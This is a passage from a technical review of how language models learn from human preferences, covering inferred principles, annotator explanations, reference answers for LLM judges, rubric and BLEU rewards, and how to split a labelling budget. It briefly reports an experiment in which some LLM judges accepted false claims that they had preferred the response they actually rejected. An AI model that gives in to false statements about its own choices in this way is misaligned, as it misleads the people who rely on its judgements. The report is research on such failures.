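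Movva and colleagues also tested whether models learn the preferences the method finds. In data from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, often because users preferred an unsafe answer. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% before the correction and 25% for random guessing. Its other scores barely changed. This is better evidence that the feature affects training than a correlation would be, but it doesn't prove why users voted as they did.

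The researchers left out prompts with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. For the paracetamol question, the method might show that annotators prefer answers that give a specific figure, but it probably couldn't show that the figure should be 4 g.

### Why a list of principles is not a specification

Even accurate principles can conflict. Suppose a constitution requires a correct dose, a short answer and a friendly tone. Candidate A gives the correct 4 g limit in a long, unfriendly answer, and candidate B gives 6 g in a short, friendly one. B wins two to one if the principles count equally, but A wins if correctness takes priority. A specification therefore needs weights or priorities as well as principles. It also needs exceptions and a rule for cases that no principle covers.

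*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this missing part matters. It split the process between a model that discovers the principles, an annotator model that applies each principle to each pair, and an "executor" that combines the votes into a label. The executor can be an LLM judge that reads the whole constitution or a fixed rule such as a majority vote. The researchers tested six models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, with 30 principles in each constitution.

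They also tested ICAI+, a refined version of ICAI that discards weak principles early and rewrites middling ones after looking at cases where each one succeeds and fails. The rewritten principles often include an exception, such as favoring specific details unless the user wants a short answer.

| Agreement between | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
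| Two models applying one principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| One model applying one principle twice | 80.5% | — |

With the same principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote labeled more than a quarter of the pairs differently, partly because many principles were narrow. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median original principle applied to fewer than 8% of the training pairs, so there were often few votes to count. When few principles apply, an LLM judge can fall back on its own preferences. The judge matched 64.5% of the held-out labels and the majority vote matched 60.7%, but some of that advantage may come from the judge rather than the constitution. With refined principles, the two were nearly equal, at 65.5% and 64.6%.

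The second row counts only cases in which both models considered the principle relevant, and they still disagreed 27.8% of the time about which response it favoured. But models disagreed with themselves 19.5% of the time when they repeated the task, so most of the disagreement would occur even if all models understood the principles the same way. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement. Among the other five, agreement was about 75% for the original principles.

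Very different constitutions can fit the same data. On PRISM, one constitution from DeepSeek v3.1 and one from GPT-4o-mini matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out labels. DeepSeek's principles included showing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Predictive accuracy can't show which list, if either, describes the annotators' reasons.

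Adding an explicit rule for combining the principles makes the result harder to read. A decision tree is a natural format for the rule because a person can follow its questions one at a time. But Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd *d*, a tree needs at least 2<sup>(*d*−1)/2</sup> endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among *d* principles, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority list needs only 2*d* + 1 endpoints, or 59. Small trees suit a specification in which one requirement overrides the next, but not one in which many weak considerations add up. In the experiments, single trees matched fewer labels than majority voting.

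### Collecting more of the reason

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by recording more when they collect the labels. For example, they can create pairs by minimal revision, changing only the dose or only the tone. RM-Bench uses such pairs for testing. In training, these pairs have the drawbacks described earlier, since the shared text provides no evidence and DPO can make both answers less likely.

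Another way is to ask about individual features. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, did this in a game about choosing mushrooms, which varied in six features such as colour, shape and smell. Participants picked the better mushroom, compared the two on each feature and described which features mattered. The training loss combines the two kinds of comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{examples}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

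Here β only sets the balance between the two, and 0.5 worked best. The method also assumes that any feature a labeller doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice, so it creates new pairs by swapping those features and keeping the label. In the paracetamol example, if a labeller mentions only the dose, the method creates three extra pairs by swapping the length, the tone or both between the candidates. Across the four pairs, each length and each tone appears equally often in the preferred answer, so only the dose can explain the labels.

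In simulations and in a study with 36 people, this method learned accurate scores from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did. The benefit was greatest when few features mattered. People who also described the important features didn't report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, though each group had just 12 members. The larger limitation is that the researchers told participants how to score the mushrooms, whereas a labeller who compares chatbot answers has to work out their own reasons. Swapping features is also harder in text, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because changing an answer's tone can change its content.

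HelpSteer3-Preference, a large dataset for language models, includes such additions. Its more than 6,400 annotators graded pairs of responses and justified their grades, and they could also answer that neither response was valid.

The grades have the best support. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work found that weighting each pair's loss by the strength of the preference gave better reward models than the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike stated payments, though, grades have no outside scale. In the parts of the dataset managed by one company, most grades were near "better", while in the part managed by another, they clustered around a tie. The prompts also differed, but the researchers suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements.

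The justifications have less direct support, because the main experiments don't compare reward models trained with and without them. A related experiment used reward models that write their own critique before giving a score. The best of these reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the best ordinary reward model. But the critique-writing models started from a different language model and needed over 100 times as much computation per judgement, so the critiques may not explain the whole gain.

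A comparison shows which response a rater preferred, but not whether either was acceptable. The "neither" option could supply that information, since it marks both responses as unacceptable. Wang and colleagues instead used it to filter the data, removing every pair that received even one "neither" vote. This may make the remaining labels more reliable, but a model trained on them gets no information about which pairs had no acceptable answer.

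### Do labellers know their own reasons?

Written justifications help only if they describe what led to the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by asking 50 people to compare AI responses and explain their decisions. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

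One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's link with the morning star comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly calls Lucifer a planet. Other explanations matched the original choice even though their writers hadn't reported the swap. Explanations written after an unnoticed swap were similar to ordinary ones in length and writing time, so developers couldn't have used these measures to filter them out.

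The study shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made, so a plausible justification is weak evidence of the real reason. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the swap happened after the choice. The page also showed only one response, so people had to rely on memory.

Movva and colleagues report a more encouraging result. In 60.4% of cases, an annotator's written explanation matched at least one of the features that distinguished the two responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Annotators therefore often mention real differences, but a similar limit applies because they may leave out the difference that decided their choice.

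LLM judges aren't a simple solution. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. When their original reasoning was still in the conversation, nine of them accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time. When the conversation contained only their choice, without the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still corrected nearly every false claim.

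### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Some choices may have no lasting reason behind them to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. They add that people can misread the task or interpret a word such as "helpful" differently. Consistent labels don't rule out this last problem, since someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may do so every time.

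The evidence comes from ratings on scales up to 100. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical text and attributed 57% of them to the rater having no real preference. They had selected these ratings for inconsistency, so the 57% doesn't show how often raters have no real preference overall.

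In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts with the same meaning. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. Inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average, and excluding them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these errors don't cancel out. But the scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and low ratings, because someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

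Comparisons avoid some of these problems. A person who rates the same greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still make the same choice between two greetings both times. But choices can be unstable too, as the repeated comparisons in the study of assistants' memory showed.

Unstable labels are a particular problem for methods such as ICAI, which ask a language model to explain every label, including arbitrary ones. Testing the resulting principles should remove the false explanations, but some can survive by chance if each principle applies to only a few pairs. Among 100 worthless principles that each apply to ten pairs, five or six would match at least eight of the ten labels by luck. For example, in one of Clifford and colleagues' runs on AlpacaEval with DeepSeek v3.1, the selected principles were right on average 88.0% of the time on the training pairs they applied to, but only 59.4%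 on new ones.

A reward model's scores can also correlate with a feature of the answers when the labels are random. Wu trained reward models after randomly reversing half the labels, which removes all information about what the annotators preferred. The scores still correlated with answer length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. A developer who looked only at the scores might conclude that the annotators liked long answers.

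The objection applies more to some questions than to others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their main concern is judgements about values, such as political neutrality or emotional support. A pharmacist who rejects "6 g" today would almost certainly reject it next week, but might well change their mind about which of two correct answers sounds kinder.

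## How much is regained when the judge can see a reference answer?

A judge can check both candidates against a reference answer even if the model in training never sees its text. Researchers can therefore measure fairly directly what comparisons lose, by keeping the judge and the training method fixed and changing only whether the judge sees a reference. The experiments comparing imitation with reinforcement learning were less direct because they changed several things at once.

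### Judging with and without a reference

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on tasks whose answers a program can't easily check. They used 11 open models as judges and 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had already marked the better response. GPT-4o wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

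| Dataset | Accuracy without a reference | Accuracy with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (ordinary instructions) | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (the worse response looks more appealing) | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| MTBench (conversations) | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum (summaries written to an instruction) | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| HREF (tasks such as extraction and rewriting) | 75.4% | 82.7% |
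| Average | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The judges made about a fifth fewer errors with references. If the human labels are right, the earlier formula for noisy labels gives at most 0.17 bits per label without a reference and 0.26 bits with one. References therefore raise this upper limit by about half, but it is still far below the 1-bit maximum.

The instructions to the judge mattered nearly as much as the reference. With an older prompt that supplied the same references but barely explained how to use them, the judges averaged only 74.0%. The new prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down content that goes beyond it. The paper's introduction reports a larger gain of 6.8 points, but that gain is measured against an older prompt that had no reference. The 73.7% in the table is a better baseline because it comes from the researchers' own reference-free prompt, which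 shares much of its wording with the new one.

Weak judges gained the most from seeing a reference answer. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. According to the paper's appendix, references improved every judge, but in its table Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. The judges also agreed with one another in 81.4% of cases, up from 76.6%.

A reference seems to help mainly when it contains something the judge lacks. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its accuracy rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%. On four of the datasets, GPT-4o's references raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 2.4 points, while references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model, raised it by 0.2 points.

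Human corrections to the references helped even strong judges. On LLMBar-Adversarial, GPT-4o scored 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after one of the researchers corrected just 23 of them. All 23 were for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, so the corrections could hardly lower its score. GPT-4.1 improved by a similar amount, from 86.7% to 88.6%, which is somewhat better evidence because the researchers hadn't picked the pairs from its errors.

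### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines how a judge's own knowledge affects its need for a reference. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Experts marked responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Each judge was then shown one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one.

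The table separates questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The figures are Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Got wrong: no reference | Got wrong: own answer as reference | Got wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
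| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. Human references closed most of the gap. This supports the earlier point that judging a factual answer takes the same knowledge as writing it.

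Some methods ask the judge to write its own reference first. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this raises the correlation between a model's accuracy at answering and its accuracy as a judge by 0.35 on average. This makes choosing a judge easier, because developers can pick the model that answers best. But the method adds no outside information, and it can reinforce the judge's own mistakes. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answers as references cut its agreement with the experts from 0.30 to 0.16.

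A reference written by a model also helps, provided someone checks it. In another of Krumdick and colleagues' tests, limited to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with human-written ones.

### Training on the better labels

Shi and colleagues then tested whether more accurate labels lead to a better model. DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model, wrote references for 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total. The researchers first trained two smaller models on these references with SFT. Each model then wrote five responses to every instruction and judged all ten possible pairs itself. The response with the best average result became the preferred one, the response with the worst became the rejected one, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The researchers ran this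 procedure with and without showing the judge DeepSeek's reference.

The table also includes ArmoRM, a reward model its developers trained on other preference data. The scores are for AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH), where an LLM judges the responses.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AE | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AH | Qwen2.5-7B-SFT, AE | Qwen2.5-7B-SFT, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
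| DPO with ArmoRM, no references | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then comparisons without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then comparisons with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement over SFT came from comparisons made without references. For Llama on AlpacaEval, these comparisons added 13.6 points, and showing the judge the references added another 5.6. The other three gains from references were 4.9, 4.9 and 2.3 points, and the last is small given that each score has an error margin of about ±2 points. With references, the models' own judgements worked about as well as ArmoRM's, so the references replaced the preference labels that ArmoRM's developers had needed.

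These gains measure only part of what reference answers contribute, because both versions of the judge had already learned from DeepSeek's references through SFT. The "without references" row shows a model that had imitated the references but couldn't consult them while judging. A fuller comparison is SFT on references alone against DPO with ArmoRM alone. SFT did better on three of the four scores, although its references came from a model far stronger than the models being trained.

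Even with the reference, the judge can only choose among answers the model has sampled. If the model states the 4 g limit in 2% of its answers, a set of five will include the limit only about 10% of the time. SFT on the references can raise that 2% before the comparisons start.

The benchmark scores also need some caution, because a language model wrote the references, language models scored the results, and no humans rated the trained models. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so the benchmark judges rate its answers highly. A judge that picks whichever candidate is closer to DeepSeek's answer may be rewarding DeepSeek's style as well as its content.

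To see whether the method needs such a strong source, the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini. SFT alone scored 28.7 on AlpacaEval and 40.7 on Arena-Hard. Comparisons without references brought the scores to 42.6 and 41.7, and comparisons with references brought them to 44.4 and 58.3. The weaker references still helped, but they added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, whereas DeepSeek's references had added similar amounts to the two benchmarks. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is a reason not to read much into the exact size of any single gain.

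Shi and colleagues split the benchmark questions by type and found that references helped both Llama and Qwen substantially in coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, references helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. This is consistent with the finding that references matter most when judging requires knowledge. The overall scores support that finding less clearly, because Arena-Hard has more coding and mathematics than AlpacaEval, yet DeepSeek's references helped slightly less on Arena-Hard.

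### Turning a reference into a reward

Developers can also skip the pairwise label and score each response directly against the reference. The simplest methods measure similarity. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, convert the model's response *y* and the reference *y*\* into embeddings and use the cosine of the angle between them as the reward:

$$r(y,y^*)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}$$

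Unlike SFT, the similarity reward gives partial credit to an answer that makes the reference answer's points in other words. Qwen-7B won 26.34% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training with this reward and 21.01% after SFT on the same data. Training with SFT first and then the similarity reward raised the win rate to 30.73%.

The results on other tests were mixed. With a different dataset and the smaller of two embedding models, training with the similarity reward left Qwen-7B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, unchanged at 56.7%, while SFT raised it to 65.2%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the similarity reward led to a higher score than SFT, 44.3% against 41.6%. Working code and code with a small bug can have nearly identical embeddings, which may explain the programming result. The embeddings of "4 g" and "6 g" may also be nearly identical.

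Word overlap is cruder still. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of a response's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

Here *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of the response's *n*-word sequences that match the reference, and BP is a penalty for responses shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "Adults should take no more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours". The same sentence with "6 g" instead of "4 g" matches 12 of 13 single words, 10 of 12 pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 6 of 10 four-word sequences, for a score of 0.76. The correct answer "Eight 500 mg tablets a day at most" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

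Despite such failures, BLEU works surprisingly well on average. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. It was correct more than 72% of the time with one reference from a strong model, and 74.2% of the time with five references. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 76.7%, and always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%. Combining BLEU with a reward model did better than either alone, so the references contained information about people's preferences that the reward model had missed.

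Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, again scored by an LLM judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, after initial SFT) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
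| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only to 35.3, so most of BLEU's gain came from the references. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with the reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

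Word overlap did much worse in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Llama scored only 56.4 on AlpacaEval when the DPO pairs were chosen by ROUGE, a related measure, compared with 73.1 when they were chosen by a judge that read the reference. The two studies used different measures and training methods. Shi and colleagues' models had also already been trained to imitate the same references, which may have left them less to learn from word overlap.

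### Rubrics written from references

A rubric is a checklist of what a response to a particular prompt should contain. Inverse Constitutional AI has to guess such criteria from labels, whereas a language model can take many of them directly from a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the rubrics have 7 to 20 items, each with a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*. One version of the reward is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies:

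$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the response meets item *j* and 0 if not. In the other version, which worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

In one of the medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but recommends starting with about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky. The rubric lists the formula and the 150 mEq recommendation as essential, and the reason for a partial correction as important.

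The experiment includes two tests of what a reference answer adds. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on about 3,500 medical prompts, then tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score, no reference | 23.9% |
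| Judge gives a score after reading a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written without references | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written from references | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

A reference added 7.8 points when the judge scored responses directly and 3.9 points when another model used it to write a rubric. HealthBench's use of rubrics probably favours models trained on checklists, which makes the low score for SFT less informative. This bias matters less when comparing results with and without a reference, because both models in each comparison were trained with the same kind of reward.

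Some of the rubric's value comes from the model that writes it. For one chemistry question, the entire reference is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The rubric has seven items, including an explanation of polarity and an example of how emulsifiers affect solubility. The model must have drawn these additions from the question and its own knowledge, so they could contain its mistakes. The model's contribution may also explain why rubrics written without any reference did about as well as direct scoring with one.

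These direct rewards still depend on whether any of the model's sampled responses contain the right content. Chang et al. and Gunjal et al. both used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. If every response omits the right dose, they all lose the same rubric points, so training gives the model no incentive to include it.

According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), later work has added rubrics to tasks that already have checkable answers. An exact-match reward accepts a mathematics solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, but a rubric can penalise the faulty steps.

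### When the reference is wrong

Errors in references are common enough to matter. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. Fifteen of the references gave a wrong answer or reached the right one through invalid reasoning.

To measure the harm from wrong references, they edited correct ones to make the final answer wrong while keeping the style similar. The judges' agreement with experts was 0.21 with these references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.50 with a reference taken at random from another question. The judges could apparently ignore an irrelevant reference, but a plausible wrong one led them to reject correct responses. In a few cases, a judge detected the error and overruled the reference.

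Overruling causes trouble of its own when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken or out of date. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately replaced the answers to factual questions and told judges to grade by the new reference. A judge should then accept an answer that matches the replacement and reject one that matches the original. With random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy changed as follows:

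| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with written-out reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and the largest drops came from judges rejecting answers that matched the new reference. When the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed, the problem almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of LLM judges because neither larger models nor more detailed instructions reliably fixed it. But GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points across the four datasets, so the limitation seems to apply mostly to older or weaker judges.

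Following the reference more closely improves a judge only if the reference is correct. Suppose health authorities lowered the paracetamol limit to 3 g and the reference was updated. GPT-4o might still accept 4 g from memory, while a judge like GPT-5 would apply the new figure. But if someone had mistyped the limit in the reference as 6 g, the judge that followed it more closely would be more dangerous. A rubric would make the error harder to avoid, because "states a limit of 6 g" could become an essential item.

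### When one reference is too narrow

Even a correct reference is only one of many good answers. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, includes the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The answer under test explained that the two characters have no names, based on a sensible reading of the question. The reference answered a different reading, such as "Who plays the girl in the 2003 film?" The LLM judge ignored the reference and accepted the answer. Because the researchers were checking whether verdicts followed the reference, they counted this as the judge's only error in 30 cases, although they found the answer itself hard to fault.

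A judge that follows its instructions more strictly would reject such answers. Shi and colleagues' prompt, for example, discourages content that goes beyond the reference. A response to the paracetamol question might warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The reference doesn't include this warning, so the judge could mark the response down for a helpful addition.

Scoring against a single reference has done less harm in tests than one might expect. On WildBench's creative tasks, where a single reference should be most restrictive, Chang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with a reward model and 60.4 with SFT. One reason may be that the reward is only used to rank a model's own responses to the same prompt. A valid alternative is not penalized if the other responses are just as far from the reference.

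The choice of reference makes more difference. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU matched people's preferences over 72% of the time with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 69.5% of the time with longer references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were about 4.5 times as long as the candidates. With references from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, BLEU matched people's preferences 60.9% of the time, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer.

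Using several references gives a valid alternative answer more chances to match one. In Shi and colleagues' tests, judges compared each pair of answers once per reference and took a majority vote. Five references from different models raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3%, while three raised it to 82.2%. Adding references won't help if the models writing them all interpret an ambiguous question the same way.

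## What do reference answers and comparisons cost, and how should a budget be split?

Reference answers help both the model that imitates them and the judge that consults them, but someone has to write them. A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on reference answers, comparisons or a mixture. The best choice depends on the price of each, the size of the budget and what the starting model can already do.

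### A thousand training runs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested this choice in more than 1,000 training runs. Each model went through SFT on demonstrations and then DPO on preference pairs, with demonstrations making up all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples. The budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the Llama and Qwen models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

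The researchers trained a separate model for each of four tasks: summarizing, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school-level word problems. Within each task, either people produced both kinds of data or a model did, so that a difference in quality wouldn't distort the comparison.

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, mixtures with more preference data did better. The results were similar with KTO, another method for training on preference data. On the three tasks other than following instructions, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

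The smaller dataset had 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs. The larger one had 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs but did no better. Either the extra demonstrations added almost nothing, or they did some harm, as too much SFT did in the card game, and the extra pairs made up for it.

Counting examples also slightly favors preference data, because each pair contains two responses. The pairs came from existing datasets for three tasks, and the researchers created them with GPT-4o for mathematics, so a model could learn from the preferred responses some of what it would learn from demonstrations. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

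### The cold start

Models did poorly when DPO started from the pretrained model without any SFT, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. The smallest models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarizing and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Giving SFT less than 10% of the budget raised scores on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

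To find the cause, they read 50 responses to GSM8K problems from each version of the model. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in a set format, but the pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, the model wrote out some reasoning, but not in the required format. When 1,000 of the 10,000 examples were demonstrations instead, it adopted the format and solved many more problems.

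Their explanation is that DPO penalises responses far from what the starting model would write, and the starting model rarely writes in this format. A short round of SFT moves the starting point. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, slightly improved the mathematics scores, which supports this explanation. An implied lead of 0.3 points requires the odds between two responses to grow about 20-fold with β = 0.1 and about 400-fold with β = 0.05, so the model has to move further at the lower value.

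Features shared by both answers cancel out in a comparison, which may also contribute. If the preferred and rejected solutions both use the required format, the label doesn't teach the model to use it, just as a liver warning in both candidates adds nothing to the score. A demonstration teaches the format even without a bad example for contrast.

### How exact does the split have to be?

A follow-up suggests that most splits are good enough. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, used the same four tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, the splits that came within a 10% tolerance of the best score covered 55 to 75% of the possible range. They excluded preference training without SFT from their tests with unequal prices because it consistently did worse than the other splits.

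A 10% tolerance is generous, because a model with 72% accuracy would count as near-optimal if the best model had 80%. The researchers also scored summaries by word overlap with the reference, which probably favours imitation, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better summary.

The two papers can both be right if scores rise slowly at these dataset sizes. Suppose four times as much data raises a score by only 3%. A split that scores 3% below the best one then counts as near-optimal, even though it wastes three-quarters of the data. The choice of split therefore matters mainly to developers who want to save on labels, and less to those who just need a good model.

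Wang, Verma and colleagues propose trying five splits on a small model, then using the middle of the acceptable range for the large one. In their existing runs, this kept the larger model within 5% of its best score in 94.3% of cases. The method saves computation but not labels, because the five trials include one with only demonstrations and one with only comparisons, each at the full budget. A developer with a $10,000 budget would therefore need $20,000 of data. A smaller trial would be cheaper but could lead to the wrong split, because SFT looks best when data is scarce.

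### What does one label cost?

Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each synthetic demonstration and $0.0011 for each synthetic preference label from GPT-4o, at February 2025 prices. For human work, they used published figures of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They describe the ratio of human demonstration to comparison prices as between 2:1 and 1:1, but these figures put it between about 1.5:1 and 0.75:1, so a human demonstration could cost less than a comparison.

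The human figures are also old. The price of a demonstration comes from a 2021 paper on building benchmarks, and the price of a comparison comes from a 2024 paper on AI feedback. Neither price is for expert work. More recent sources give a much wider range of figures for comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) cover judgements of chatbot responses, and *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) covers judgements of pairs of code samples. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators read two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared documents such as case analyses and contract clauses.

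| Source | Time per judgement | Price per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* | about 40 seconds | about €0.16 |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | about 57 seconds | — |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–$0.70 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.9 minutes (median) | $4 or $32 |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | 7 minutes | — |
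| *GDPval* | 109 minutes | $86 |

The two prices for lawyers value their time at $125 an hour if they were recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour if they were at large firms. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so these prices are estimates of what their time was worth, not actual payments.

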